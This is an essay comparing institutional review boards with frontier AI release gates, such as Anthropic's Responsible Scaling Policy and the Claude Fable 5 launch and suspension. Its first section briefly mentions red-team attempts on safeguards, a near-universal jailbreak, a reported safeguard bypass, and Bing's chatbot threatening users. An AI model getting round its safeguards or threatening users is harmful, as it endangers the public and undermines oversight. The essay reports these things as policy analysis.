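# How safety review gates turn into procedure when their evidence is thin: ethics boards and AI release decisions

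## What a review gate is and what makes its evidence thin

A review gate is a required approval that can delay, change or stop an activity before it starts. One of the best known in science is the institutional review board (IRB), a US committee that must approve most research on human participants. Many other countries call it a research ethics committee. A much newer kind comes from frontier safety frameworks, policies in which AI developers set out the safeguards that different model capabilities require. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023.

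Both kinds of gate exist because someone could get hurt and the person who wants to go ahead is a poor judge of the danger. In both cases, reviewers often have little evidence on how dangerous the activity is, and less on whether their review makes it safer. Completed paperwork can then replace a judgement about risk.

### The five parts of a gate

The trigger determines which activities need approval. The evidence is what the reviewers look at, and the threshold is the level of risk or protection that separates approval from refusal. The decider makes the final decision, and the consequence is what happens to the activity afterward.

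For a small study in 2009, Rob Knight, who studies how skin bacteria move between people, wanted to rub a cotton swab on one volunteer and then on another. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander described the case in 2023 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He was reviewing *From Oversight to Overkill*, a book critical of institutional review boards (IRBs) by Simon Whitney, a physician and lawyer who once sat on Stanford's IRB.

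In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the AI model Claude Mythos Preview to a group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers because models of its class could help attackers as much as defenders. On 9 June, the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

| Part | Knight's swab study | Release of Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Research on human participants | A model more capable than any Anthropic had made generally available |
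| Evidence | Knight's own account, which put the risk near zero, like kissing someone's hand | Capability tests, plus attempts by staff and outsiders to defeat the safeguards |
| Threshold | Ethical standards for participants, as the board read them | Safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse" |
| Decider | The IRB | Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Consequence | Months of delay and a demand that the consent form warn of smallpox, then approval | Release, with requests on some subjects going to a weaker model |

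Most of the evidence for Fable 5 is in its system card, which Anthropic published with the model to report its tests and safeguards. The decision-makers are those named in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect a month after the release.

In both cases the threshold is the weak part. Smallpox has been extinct in the wild since the 1970s, so no further evidence about swabs could have shown the board whether the warning belonged on the form. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. Its finding of "strong enough" was a judgement about its own product.

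Three days after the release, a second gate, a US export directive, took the model offline, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a way to bypass some of the safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic maintained that weaker models could do everything the reported technique had achieved, and pointed out that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on such findings. This account comes from the company whose product was suspended.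 Still, the government clearly had the power to stop a release, and Anthropic had no published standard to consult beforehand on when it would do so.

### Evidence about the hazard and evidence about the gate

Evidence about the hazard covers how often and how badly the reviewed activity causes harm, and evidence about the gate covers whether the review reduces that harm. Either can be thin while the other is strong.

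Medicine has plenty of evidence about harms, but much less about the boards that review its research. Toxicologists have long measured liver damage from drugs, and *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses it as its example of a harm for which regulators have both statistics and probability models. Commenting on Alexander's review, Whitney wrote that no national database shows how many proposed experiments boards have rejected as abusive. He knew of no board that tries to keep count, or that had let outsiders check whether its suggestions improved a study. Astral Codex Ten reported in a follow-up post that he called the field "a largely data-free zone".

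*Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024) states that IRBs have been proven to make research safer for participants. If Whitney is right about the missing records, it is hard to see what that proof could be. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) is more guarded. It reports that opinions on the boards' effectiveness are mixed and that critics complain of widely varying decisions. It also cites surveys in which people generally regard the boards as useful, though this doesn't show that the boards prevent injuries.

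Thalidomide shows the reverse combination. Its makers promoted the sedative as safe in pregnancy without testing it for that, so there was almost no evidence about the hazard. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept it off the market, while in Europe, where it was sold, it harmed some 10,000 infants. Evidence about a gate is rarely stronger than this contrast. Jason Crawford describes the case in Roots of Progress' *Who regulates the regulators?*, a 2023 essay that is otherwise hostile to gates. One drug cannot show that the FDA's review does more good than harm overall, and Crawford thinks the agency has become far too cautious.

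For frontier AI, both kinds of evidence are thin, but to different degrees. Testers attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the Fable 5 launch, which provides a fair amount of evidence about whether they block known kinds of misuse. It is much less clear how much serious harm would follow without them. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two problems. The first, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, is that people can list the possible events but cannot put probabilities on them. The second is that, with AI, some of the events may not be on anyone's list. Tests do little to solve the second problem, because testers look for what they have already imagined. Banks ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, but none included a steep enough fall in house prices.

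### Drift into procedure

A review gate drifts into procedure when reviewers start checking whether applicants completed the steps instead of whether the risk is acceptable. Thin evidence makes this more likely, because reviewers can check a form for a signature even when they can't tell whether a study is dangerous.

One of the two ways a review gate turns into procedure is accretion, in which requirements accumulate without evidence that they protect anyone. One surgeon who wrote to Astral Codex Ten had joined an approved study to collect slivers of normal skin, three millimetres wide, from incisions already open for other operations. The consent form for the operation was one page long, but the form for the skin sample was six, and the surgeon had to read all six aloud. Three patients in a row offered to sign but refused to listen to the rest, and the surgeon gave up after a day.

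When a review gate hollows out, the documents remain but no finding would stop or change the activity. A board can be slow to approve a study and still fail to act when patients are in danger. Another correspondent, a clinical researcher, described a hospital whose board took six months longer than most other sites to let a liver study begin. The lead investigator there then left liver test results, including one at a critical level, unread for months while patients kept receiving the drug. When the site reported this, the board acknowledged receiving the report but took no further action.

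People with grievances are the most likely to write in, so these stories are weak evidence of how common either form is. A third researcher, who works with several leading institutions, had never had an IRB reject a study or ask for more than trivial changes. A good gate with careful applicants could produce that record, but so could a gate that does little real checking.

A review gate differs from a procedure if someone can name a finding that would change the decision. Nobody could do so for the smallpox warning. For Fable 5, the answer is partial. Concern about hacking ability kept Mythos Preview from general release in April, so the gate had some force. At the June launch, however, Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had, in a brief test, made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour. The company released the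 model anyway. It reasoned that nobody can rule out such techniques entirely, and that the realistic aim is to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. That position is defensible, but the announcement contains no figure for how cheap a jailbreak would have had to be to stop the launch.

### How far ethics boards and AI gates compare

Crawford treats IRBs as one instance of a general pattern. A disaster leads to a review process, a second disaster happens anyway, and everyone concludes that the review was too lax. Loosening the rules later looks like indifference to safety, so they only tighten. According to Roots of Progress, regulators are blamed for whatever goes wrong but not for what they delay, and they get no credit for the good things they let through. US environmental impact statements were under ten typewritten pages at first, but averaged 586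 pages from 2013 to 2017. Crawford would rely more on other tools such as liability law, which he credits with most of a roughly 90 per cent fall in factory injuries. He mentions AI only in passing, as another area where liability might work. He picked his cases for their failures, and he grants that building codes and restaurant inspections seem to have improved safety without crushing their industries. So although the mechanism is real, how often it operates remains an open question.

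In the discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one of Alexander's readers saw the slowness of IRBs as an advantage. The reader suggested an IRB model for AI research as part of a package to slow it down, but admitted there were seven obvious reasons it would not work. Another reader mentioned a colleague who was looking into "IRBs for AI". A gate adopted for its slowness would be procedure from the start, because no finding about a particular model would affect the decision. People who want delay would do better to argue for a moratorium.

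Alexander's own objection was legal. IRBs have power because federal research funders, journals, universities and drug regulators require them. A company that takes no federal funds and publishes its own results could ignore them. AI gates are indeed mostly voluntary. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, and issued five versions of it between February and July 2026. The June suspension shows that a government can step in, but it used export controls, not a standing review process.

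The people at risk differ too. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* and *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) both observe that IRBs consider direct effects on research participants but not the later uses of the research. Participants can also refuse to take part, while members of the public who suffer an AI-assisted cyberattack were never asked to consent, so the consent process, to which boards devote so much of their effort, has no real counterpart in an AI release.

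Evidence is also thin when the hazard changes quickly. A drug molecule stays the same after approval, but, as Carpenter and Ezell stress, developers and customers can alter an AI model's risk by retraining it or building it into new software. A more capable successor may also follow within months. Ethics reviewers have occasionally faced a similar problem. When scientists proposed infecting healthy volunteers with the COVID-19 virus, Bull, Jamrozik and colleagues (2020) warned in *SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies* that reviewers would have to weigh the risks while the epidemiology was shifting and in dispute. According to Chiu and Hampshire (2025) in *Response to comment about article ‘changes in memory and cognition’*, the British team published its assessment of risks and benefits before starting its study.

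The largest difference is the size of the possible harm. A review board usually knows in advance how many people a misjudged trial could hurt, and the next board can learn from the mistake. Anthropic's policy addresses catastrophes, up to threats to human existence, after which nobody may get a second attempt. Carpenter and Ezell caution that being able to imagine the end of the world does not by itself justify the most restrictive rule available.

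The record of ethics boards mainly shows how reviewers behave when they are held responsible for visible mistakes and nobody measures their other mistakes. It provides very little evidence about how dangerous AI is.

### Whether to wait for better evidence

One response to thin evidence is to require nothing until there is more. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he insisted that regulation rest on empirical evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that setting the bar too high leads to systematic neglect, because the existing evidence is a skewed sample of the risks. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what they can measure, and there is no data on harms that have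 never happened. A policy that responds only to existing evidence has the same gaps and removes a reason to fill them. Casper and his coauthors also note that opponents of tobacco regulation made the same demand for proof in the 1960s. That precedent shows that the demand can be used to delay regulation, but not whether a particular demand is unreasonable.

As a remedy, they propose process regulation, which limits how developers go about their work, for example by making them register models, commission outside risk assessments or report incidents. They argue that thin evidence is a reason to start this kind of regulation, even though it can be a fair reason to postpone substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems.

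A release gate falls on both sides of this line, since it requires documents and can also block a release. The argument therefore supports requiring documents more strongly than it supports the veto. Crawford's objection also applies to it. Casper and colleagues consider the burden of some misdirected paperwork, in a scheme for registering large models, practically negligible beside the risks of AI. That may well be true in the first year, but process requirements accumulate over decades, and the six-page consent form for a sliver of skin was one of them. Casper and colleagues partly address this through outside scrutiny. Their list of measures includes publishing the documents and letting courts compare them across developers, so that someone has a reason to read them.

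A lack of recorded harm is weak evidence of safety, especially when the record is short. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster before the 1986 launch that destroyed it. Nine successes in a row are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 28 per cent per flight.

A gate can shorten that period of ignorance, which is part of the reason to have one. Carpenter and Ezell define the FDA's method as compulsory testing tied to a veto. They explain that it works because the regulator's standard is higher than the firm's own, so firms run more tests than they otherwise would. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary version of the argument, Carpenter (2024) counts such experimentation as a source of public goods. The effect weakens after approval. Companies committed to 85 follow-up studies for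 drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. A designer who wants a gate to produce evidence has to require that evidence before approval, or keep a credible power to withdraw approval afterwards.

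## How ethics boards moved from judging risk to documenting compliance

Institutional review boards grew out of abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers with US government funding spent decades observing untreated syphilis in African American men, most of them poor and illiterate. The researchers told the men they had "bad blood". When penicillin was found to cure syphilis, the researchers did not offer it, and they kept some of the men from getting treatment. In *Regulating Human Research*, the sociologist Sarah Babb begins her history of the boards with Charles Pollard, one of the last survivors, who recalled that nobody had ever mentioned syphilis to him.

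In 1966 Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthetist, published 22 examples of ethically doubtful research at American medical schools and hospitals. Doctors at a New York hospital had given cancer cells to chronically ill and senile patients. *Institutional Review Boards* (1998) lists both among the reasons for having boards. It is a review of the whole system by the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

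Congress responded to the anger over Tuskegee with the National Research Act of 1974. Regulations under the Act required a board to approve federally funded research on people. The Act also set up a commission, which wrote the Belmont Report (1979). Under the report's principles, people should take part voluntarily and with a full understanding of the study, and researchers should minimize risks, balance them against the benefits, and choose participants fairly. The FDA issued its own rules in 1981. In 1991 the HHS rules became the basis of the Common Rule, a policy shared by 17 federal departments and agencies. It stayed virtually unchanged until a revision in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026).

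From the start, ethics boards had to make ethical judgements and comply with regulations. Babb gives the example of deciding whether a small risk of serious harm is worse than a large risk of minor harm, a question on which reasonable people can disagree. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) listed the conditions for approval in an early report on boards and social science, including a finding that the risks are "reasonable in relation to anticipated benefits". A board must also have a quorum, keep minutes and review each running study at least once a year. An outsider can check the quorum, the minutes and the dates in an afternoon. To check whether the board judged the risk well, the outsider would need to know how often such studies hurt people, and hardly anyone had collected that information.

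### The volunteer boards and the warning of June 1998

For about 25 years the boards were amateur bodies, each run by a professor, usually unpaid, with one clerk to handle the paperwork. Babb calls this the era of approximate compliance, because members took their ethical duties seriously but often paid little attention to the letter of the regulations. In 1983, for example, a team at Johns Hopkins University injected a baboon with a radioactive tracer and scanned its dopamine receptors. One of the scientists, Henry Wagner, then got onto the scanner and had a colleague inject him too. Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025), whose *Science Is the Thing* is a polemic against today's boards, infer from the published paper that the team had no approved protocol or consent form for this and saw no need for either.

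The regulations assumed a single investigator working with a few participants at one university hospital, but by the late 1990s a trial could run at hundreds of sites. Companies paid for as much as half of the research at the academic centres that the Inspector General's staff visited, and new proposals at those centres had risen by an average of 42 per cent in five years. A typical meeting at the time lasted about two and a half hours and covered 91 items (18 new studies, 9 expedited reviews, 43 amendments and 21 reports of adverse events), which left an average of about 100 seconds for each.

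The yearly review of ongoing studies suffered most, and it had already become cursory while unpaid professors still ran the boards. One board approved several reviews and amendments in the last 15 minutes of a meeting. A member of another board said he read the summaries during the meeting to see whether a patient had died, and generally asked no questions if nobody had.

The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that the boards' effectiveness was "in jeopardy", but did not claim widespread harm to participants. Its staff had talked to people from about 75 boards but had not audited any. The office's earlier inquiry into trials of four medical devices was more alarming, because it found oversight failures in every one. In one case, investigators implanted a device in three times as many people as the board had approved. In another, a project continued for six weeks after the board suspended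 it.

Federal agencies did little to catch such problems. The Office for Protection from Research Risks (OPRR), then part of the National Institutes of Health, relied on written promises from institutions, which most board staff saw as paperwork that didn't affect their work. Between April 1997 and May 1998, OPRR visited only one institution. FDA inspectors visited far more often, but they checked attendance, minutes and whether the consent form contained the required elements, not how a board knew that participants understood the form.

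The Inspector General asked for fewer procedural requirements and suggested first cutting the full annual review of every study. In return, boards would face regular evaluations of how well they protected people, with published results. Few of the interested parties supported the whole proposal. The FDA defended its inspections as having "great value". Associations representing board professionals and medical colleges had reservations about performance evaluations. The consumer group Public Citizen wanted the Inspector General to go further, and published a statement, *Thousands of Human Experimental Subjects at Risk* (1998), on the day the reports reached Congress.

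### The suspensions of 1998 to 2000

The government acted on the call for tougher oversight but mostly ignored the call for fewer procedures. OPRR inspected Duke University Medical Center in December 1998 and rejected two corrective plans. On 10 May 1999 it stopped the centre from enrolling anyone in research. The Duke Chronicle's *Government halts Duke's human research* (1999) put the number of halted studies at about 2,000. James Jollis, a cardiologist, had to send home a patient with chest pains on the first day of an experimental treatment. OPRR lifted the ban on 14 May, after Duke agreed to set up a second board, train board members, recruit more of them from outside, review some approved projects again and submit quarterly reports.

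OPRR found that the board at Duke Medical Center had not carried out "substantive and meaningful continuing review", and that the director and assistant director of the grants office sat on the board. It also cited patchy records and a failure to document a quorum, which is often the only finding that popular accounts mention. Duke Health's *Duke Medical Center Acts to Strengthen Procedures for Human Subject Studies* attributed OPRR's action to administrative procedures and not to improper care of participants. Both descriptions can be right, because a board that doesn't follow up its approvals is a danger to participants even if nobody has been hurt yet.

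Michael Carome, who ran OPRR's compliance branch, told The Duke Chronicle that the agency's stance had not changed, but its activity had increased. In the 22 months from June 1998, OPRR investigated 10 institutions on site, compared with one in the previous 14 months, and examined documents from more than 140 others. It made seven institutions suspend some or all of their federally funded research. These figures come from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Protecting Human Research Subjects* (2000), a follow-up to the 1998 report. The Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001) counts seven research centres besides Duke within a year, because it includes the FDA's actions.

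Stoppages could last much longer than Duke's. OPRR suspended all human research at Virginia Commonwealth University on 11 January 2000 because of administrative deficiencies in its ethics board. VCU News (2000) announced the end of the restrictions that December.

By April 2000 the Inspector General saw "minimal progress" on the other half of the 1998 advice, which was to give boards more flexibility and judge them by results. One obstacle was that all 17 agencies had to agree to any change to the Common Rule, whereas each could step up enforcement on its own. This explains only part of the failure, because the agencies were also free to redesign their own inspections and had not done so. The FDA raised its routine inspections of boards from 213 in the 1997 fiscal year to 336 in 1999 but kept the same narrow focus on compliance.

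### The separate shutdown at Johns Hopkins

A volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins three years after the Inspector General's first report and two years after the suspension at Duke. By then HHS had replaced OPRR with a new Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), under a different director. Popular retellings often merge the death with the earlier events: the volunteer dies in 1998, Congress demands action, and OPRR shuts down research across the country.

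Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old laboratory technician, inhaled the drug hexamethonium in the Hopkins study and died on 2 June 2001. On 19 July the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at the university. California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research* reported that this affected 2,400 studies with at least 15,000 participants. Within four days the university had received OHRP's approval of a plan to resume research, according to PBS NewsHour's *Johns Hopkins to Resume Research* (2001).

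The failure at Hopkins concerned safety. OHRP objected that the investigators had given the drug to more people before the first participant's symptoms had cleared and before telling the board about them, according to News On 6's *Johns Hopkins' studies involving human subjects suspended following healthy volunteer's death*. OHRP also faulted the board for approving the study without proper precautions.

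The first wave of the crackdown began with a report that criticized regulators for inactivity, though it had found no widespread harm. A death in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in September 1999 added to the pressure, but Duke's suspension was already over. Boards had been under heavy federal pressure for two years when a participant died in the Hopkins study. That death shows that a leading university could still miss a serious danger under such pressure. It doesn't show that the pressure was useless, since nobody knows how many other deaths it may have prevented.

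### What changed inside the institutions

Universities and hospitals had watched their peers lose permission to do research, and they had no clear guidance on how to avoid losing theirs. According to Babb, who calls this the era of hypercompliance, they adopted the most conservative reading of the regulations and hired people who could apply it. In a 2007 survey, more than half of the respondents said their board's office had at least three full-time staff, and some offices had nine or more. Many of the new administrators had advanced degrees and belonged to a profession that had barely existed ten years earlier.

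The staff took over most decisions. They determined which studies were exempt from review, told researchers what to change before a proposal reached the board, and in some cases became voting members who could approve lower-risk studies themselves. Professors still formed the majority on the boards and debated the riskiest proposals. For Babb's own book, a staff member rather than a faculty panel approved her application for exemption, and her consent form followed a template that staff had designed. When she joined Boston College's board in 2009, she worried about having to master the regulations, with their eight standard elements of consent and separate lists of conditions for different waivers, but she soon found that the professors asked the staff about them.

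Babb traces this change to how the government checks on boards. When she visited OHRP, its 22 employees oversaw more than 10,000 boards, so it usually audited an institution only after hearing of a problem. Because OHRP cannot set ethical precedents, its auditors mainly check whether the board followed the required procedures. Participants rarely sue over a board's decisions, and the 1974 Act gives them no specific right to do so. An institution therefore faces a small chance of an audit in which it must prove that it took every required step for every decision. Detailed records are the best protection, and salaried specialists keep better records than busy volunteers.

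From the mid-2000s, institutions tried to speed up ethics review because delays were obstructing biomedical research. They reduced the cost of compliance by using software and standard forms and by letting staff make more decisions. Babb lists goal displacement, in which following the procedure becomes the aim, among the unintended results. Her evidence includes interviews with more than fifty people, most of them current or former administrators. It is good evidence of who decides and why the review offices grew, but weaker evidence of whether participants became safer, which few of her interviewees could know.

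### The spread into low-risk research

The same cautious reading of the rules brought in historians, sociologists and others whose methods rarely endanger anyone. Babb stresses that institutions reinterpreted the old rules and that no new rule caused the change. Projects that had no federal funding or qualified for exemption came under a system built around medical experiments. AAUP's *Research on Human Subjects* (2006), written by a committee of professors, objects to applying the regulations to methods that pose no serious risk of harm and calls the result a threat to academic freedom.

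Critics call this mission creep. Evan Morris and colleagues argue that boards now try to remove all risk and protect the institution from all criticism. Lee Jussim, one of the coauthors, does social research at Rutgers University without federal money. The Rutgers board regularly tells researchers to stop collecting data in case they end up with more participants than they had planned. Morris wanted to be the first volunteer in his own brain-imaging study at Indiana University in 2006, with his students watching. The board asked how he would obtain consent from himself, and approved the study only after the semester had ended. Morris and his coauthors chose these cases to support their argument, and some of the complaints are their own, so the cases don't show how boards usually act.

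The spread of ethics review was also partly the institutions' choice, because they could decline to apply the federal regulations to research without federal funding. Morris and colleagues cite a count of at least 174 institutions that had done so by 2006. These institutions could still require review under their own policies, so the count does not show how many researchers avoided it. Babb describes how some administrators later campaigned for a more flexible approach, which gave sociologists and anthropologists some relief.

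The critics' difficulty is that someone has to decide which studies are low-risk. When a federal commission considered letting administrative staff review some minimal-risk research, Public Citizen objected that researchers and boards had persistently misclassified riskier studies as minimal-risk. The commission had described surgeons who tried a different technique on each side of their patients' faces, with no evidence of consent. That is a good argument for checking the classification, but it doesn't justify full review of an interview study once someone has confirmed that it is low-risk.

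### What boards discuss when they meet

Few researchers have recorded boards at work. In *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?* (2012), Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues taped 20 meetings, covering 104 proposals, at 10 leading academic medical centres between November 2006 and July 2009. For each proposal, the researchers identified the applicable Common Rule criteria that the written application had not adequately addressed, then checked whether the board raised them.

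| Criterion | Reviews in which the application left it open | Reviews in which the board then never raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising risk | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Comparing risks with benefits | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Choosing participants fairly | 52 | 31 (60%) |
| Monitoring data for safety | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Protecting privacy | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Protecting vulnerable people | 55 | 7 (13%) |

Boards paid far more attention to consent. They discussed it in 102 of the 104 reviews, and in 92 (88 per cent of all reviews) they raised questions about it or asked for changes.

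Later writers have simplified these results. Bloss, Nebeker and colleagues (2016), in *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, report that boards requested changes to the consent document in 88 per cent of cases, but the original figure includes reviews in which members only asked questions. They also report that half of the reviews, 52 of 104, did not compare risks and benefits. Boards discussed the comparison in 39 of the others, and the remaining 13 applications had already made an adequate one, as Charles Lidz explained to a trade publication in *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* (2012). Boards therefore skipped the comparison in 57 per cent of the 91 reviews where they still had to make it. Bloss and colleagues overstate the boards' neglect when they list the protection of vulnerable people among the subjects rarely discussed, since boards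 raised it in 48 of the 55 reviews that called for it.

The result is troubling because comparing risks with benefits is the central judgement the regulations ask for. But members may have read the proposal and seen no problem to raise in the meeting, or staff may have dealt with the question beforehand. Lidz suspected that boards often take the benefit for granted because they assume research is a good thing, though he was "consistently impressed" with the quality of the discussions that did take place.

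The recordings cannot show that boards once did better, because nobody made similar ones in the 1980s. The emphasis on consent forms predates hypercompliance, though the crackdown may have strengthened it. In 1998, the HHS Office of Inspector General had already noted that boards gave much of their attention to the form as the means of informing participants.

### Five explanations for the drift

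One explanation is the pattern Jason Crawford describes, in which regulators are blamed for the harm they allow but not for the good they delay. There was plenty of such pressure. After the Hopkins suspension, a Relias Media trade newsletter ran the headline *Public says no such thing as too much regulation*. But the pattern usually starts with a disaster, and the Duke case, which alarmed the research world, did not. Delay also drew blame. Regulators let Duke and Hopkins resume within days, and institutions later reorganised their offices because researchers would not tolerate the waits. Those complaints made reviews faster but did much less to remove requirements.

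Critics also blame the shift towards documentation on sanctions for missing paperwork. Between October 1998 and June 2002, federal regulators sent compliance letters to 155 institutions and cited all but 13 of them, for 1,120 failings in total. *Common compliance problems* (2004) attributes 27 per cent of these failings to consent forms and procedures, 25 per cent to boards' initial reviews and 10 per cent to continuing reviews. Written policies made up 8 per cent and records nearly as much, so purely documentary faults were perhaps a sixth of the total. In 26 cases researchers had failed to obtain any consent. The line between documentary and substantive faults is not clear, since a consent citation could concern a missing paragraph. But the Inspector General also judged that OPRR had cited institutions for substantive failings with direct consequences for participants.

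The paperwork requirements came mainly with the corrective action that followed the failure. In its letter on restarting research at Hopkins, OHRP (2001) required minutes documenting that each study had been individually reviewed and approved by a vote. The failure had been medical, but the university now had to show from its records that it had reviewed its other studies. Kristina Borror, who directed OHRP's compliance division, gave institutions similar general advice: "If you don't document it, you can't show you did it".

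In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton used the term goal displacement for officials learning to value a rule for its own sake and forgetting its purpose. The question about how Morris would obtain consent from himself is almost a textbook case. Merton was describing career bureaucrats, whose training and promotion reward conformity. But the full annual review became an empty routine under part-time volunteers without such careers, who had too many studies and a legal duty to review them all. Professional staff may well have made goal displacement worse, but overload was enough to cause it.

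*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, fits the period after 1998 better. It argues that auditors often examine an organisation's systems of control because the work itself is too hard to assess, and that organisations then rearrange themselves to suit the audit. The FDA inspected minutes and consent forms to judge whether people were safe, and institutions built offices to produce those records. Babb's comparison with other countries is consistent with this argument. She finds that organisations employ fewer and less skilled compliance staff where governments supervise more closely and give clearer instructions. But not every audit was a ritual. The Inspector General described some of OPRR's rare site visits as the most probing reviews of boards that its staff had come across.

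John Meyer and Brian Rowan proposed in 1977 that organisations adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, and then carry on working much as before. This fits the volunteer era fairly well, when institutions filed their promises with OPRR and most board staff saw no effect on what they did. It is less useful for the later period. Babb points out that the old faculty boards already served as symbols, so appearances cannot explain why academic medical centres went on to spend a median of $781,224 a year on their boards. The new offices changed how researchers worked, but their records remained disconnected from participants' experience. In 2000 the HHS Office of Inspector General still found that boards knew little about what happened when researchers asked people for consent.

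Meyer and Rowan's theory explains how detached structures lead to hollowing out, and Power's explains how audits lead to accretion. The American boards hollowed out first, and the attempt to correct this helped cause accretion. Hollowing out still continued in some places, since boards could document every approval without knowing what researchers were doing.

### The case for the boards

The boards' defenders can point first to research abuses, which continued after Tuskegee. In 1999 officials discovered that researchers at the veterans' hospital in West Los Angeles had done risky research without participants' consent. Before 1974 the main safeguard was the investigator's conscience, and that did not stop Tuskegee from going on for decades. Even Morris and colleagues, who think the costs of today's boards far outweigh the benefits, call protecting participants a vital responsibility.

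Many researchers also have little to complain about, like the one in the previous section whose studies had never needed more than trivial changes. Federal research that the AAUP cites found that boards rejected few proposals outright but approved fewer than 20 per cent as submitted. Those figures could mean that boards improve most studies or that they ask for needless changes to most of them.

Records are useful too, because without minutes nobody outside the room can tell whether a board considered a study or approved it without scrutiny. Some of the worst findings of the 1990s came from comparing what boards had approved with what investigators had done. To address the gaps he found, Lidz proposed a checklist for the chair, to make sure that members settled each criterion before moving on. Such a checklist would prompt a judgement, but it could become another form to complete if nobody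 looks at the reasons behind the ticks.

Finally, the system gives participants somewhere to complain. In one study, researchers kept contacting people who had refused to take part, until some of them filed a complaint. According to the Inspector General, OPRR found that the board had never reviewed the recruitment plan, which included a document on how to persuade reluctant people. At Virginia Commonwealth University, a participant's relative objected that a study was collecting his family's medical history without his permission. His privacy concern was reasonable, but OPRR's intervention stopped all human research at the university, including studies that had nothing to do with him.

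## Naming the harm and finding out how often it happens

At Virginia Commonwealth University, a complaint about one family's privacy led regulators to stop every human study, whatever its risks. A designer can avoid that kind of mismatch by working out who could be hurt, how, and how often before deciding how much review an activity should get.

Ethics boards sometimes judge a study risky without naming the harm. At a 2013 National Academies workshop, Brian Mustanski of Northwestern University described seeking approval for a study that asked young lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people about mental health, drug use and sexual behaviour. A community organisation's board approved it within a month, but the university's board took six months and four rounds of review. The university's board asked mostly about risk, and decided that the study posed slightly more than minimal risk without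 specifying the risk. By the time the study had gone back to the community board, approval had taken 10 months of a 24-month grant. The university's board had accepted the confidentiality plan, so it probably feared that the questions would upset people. When Mustanski asked his participants, about 90 per cent said they were comfortable or very comfortable answering.

The National Academies' 2003 report *Protecting Participants and Facilitating Social and Behavioral Sciences Research* lists six kinds of harm: physical, psychological, social, economic, legal, and harm to dignity, which occurs when researchers treat people merely as a means. How a harm comes about matters as much as its kind. Questions about gang violence may distress the person who answers them, while a leak that reveals who took part could lead to violent retaliation. A counsellor on call helps with the distress but does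 not prevent the leak.

### How often research hurts people

Phase 1 trials give a new drug to a small group of people to look for side effects and a safe dose. Healthy volunteers get no medical benefit from taking part. In 2015 Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues published an analysis of 394 such trials, none of them for cancer drugs, in *The BMJ*. According to Penn Today, 34 of the 11,028 participants (0.31 per cent) had a serious adverse event, such as one that threatens life or puts someone in hospital. The drug caused 11 of these events, study procedures caused 7, and the other 16 were unrelated to either. The research therefore seriously harmed about one participant in 600, and the drugs killed or permanently disabled nobody, though many people think these trials are very risky for healthy volunteers. Minor harm was common, since 64 per cent of participants had at least one adverse event,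 most often a headache.

All these trials took place between 2004 and 2011 at three Pfizer sites that did only phase 1 work. The rate may be higher where staff have less practice. Ellen Roche, the healthy volunteer who died, was in a university study at Johns Hopkins. Only 4,620 people filled the 11,028 places, and many of them joined several trials. *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy-Volunteer Research through a Model-Organism Framework* points out that little is known about the cumulative risk to repeat volunteers, and that boards cannot account for it while they assess one study at a time.

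Ethics boards reviewing surveys and interviews worry most about distress. *Does it hurt to ask?* (Jaffe, DiLillo and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 73,959 adults in 70 samples who had answered research questions about trauma. Some felt immediate distress, but it was not extreme, and people generally did not regret taking part. People with a history of trauma felt more distress, particularly in interviews.

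Experiments have had similar results. In *Does Answering Survey Questions About Mental Health Cause Distress?*, Paing, O'Keefe and colleagues ran one experiment with 337 people, using questions about anxiety and depression, and another with 871, using questions about trauma symptoms. They decided in advance that an effect on distress smaller than a fifth of a standard deviation would be too small to matter, and the effect was below that limit in both experiments. In the first, it was about a tenth of a standard deviation, which was distinguishable from zero. These averages cannot exclude rare severe reactions, and none of these results concerns leaks.

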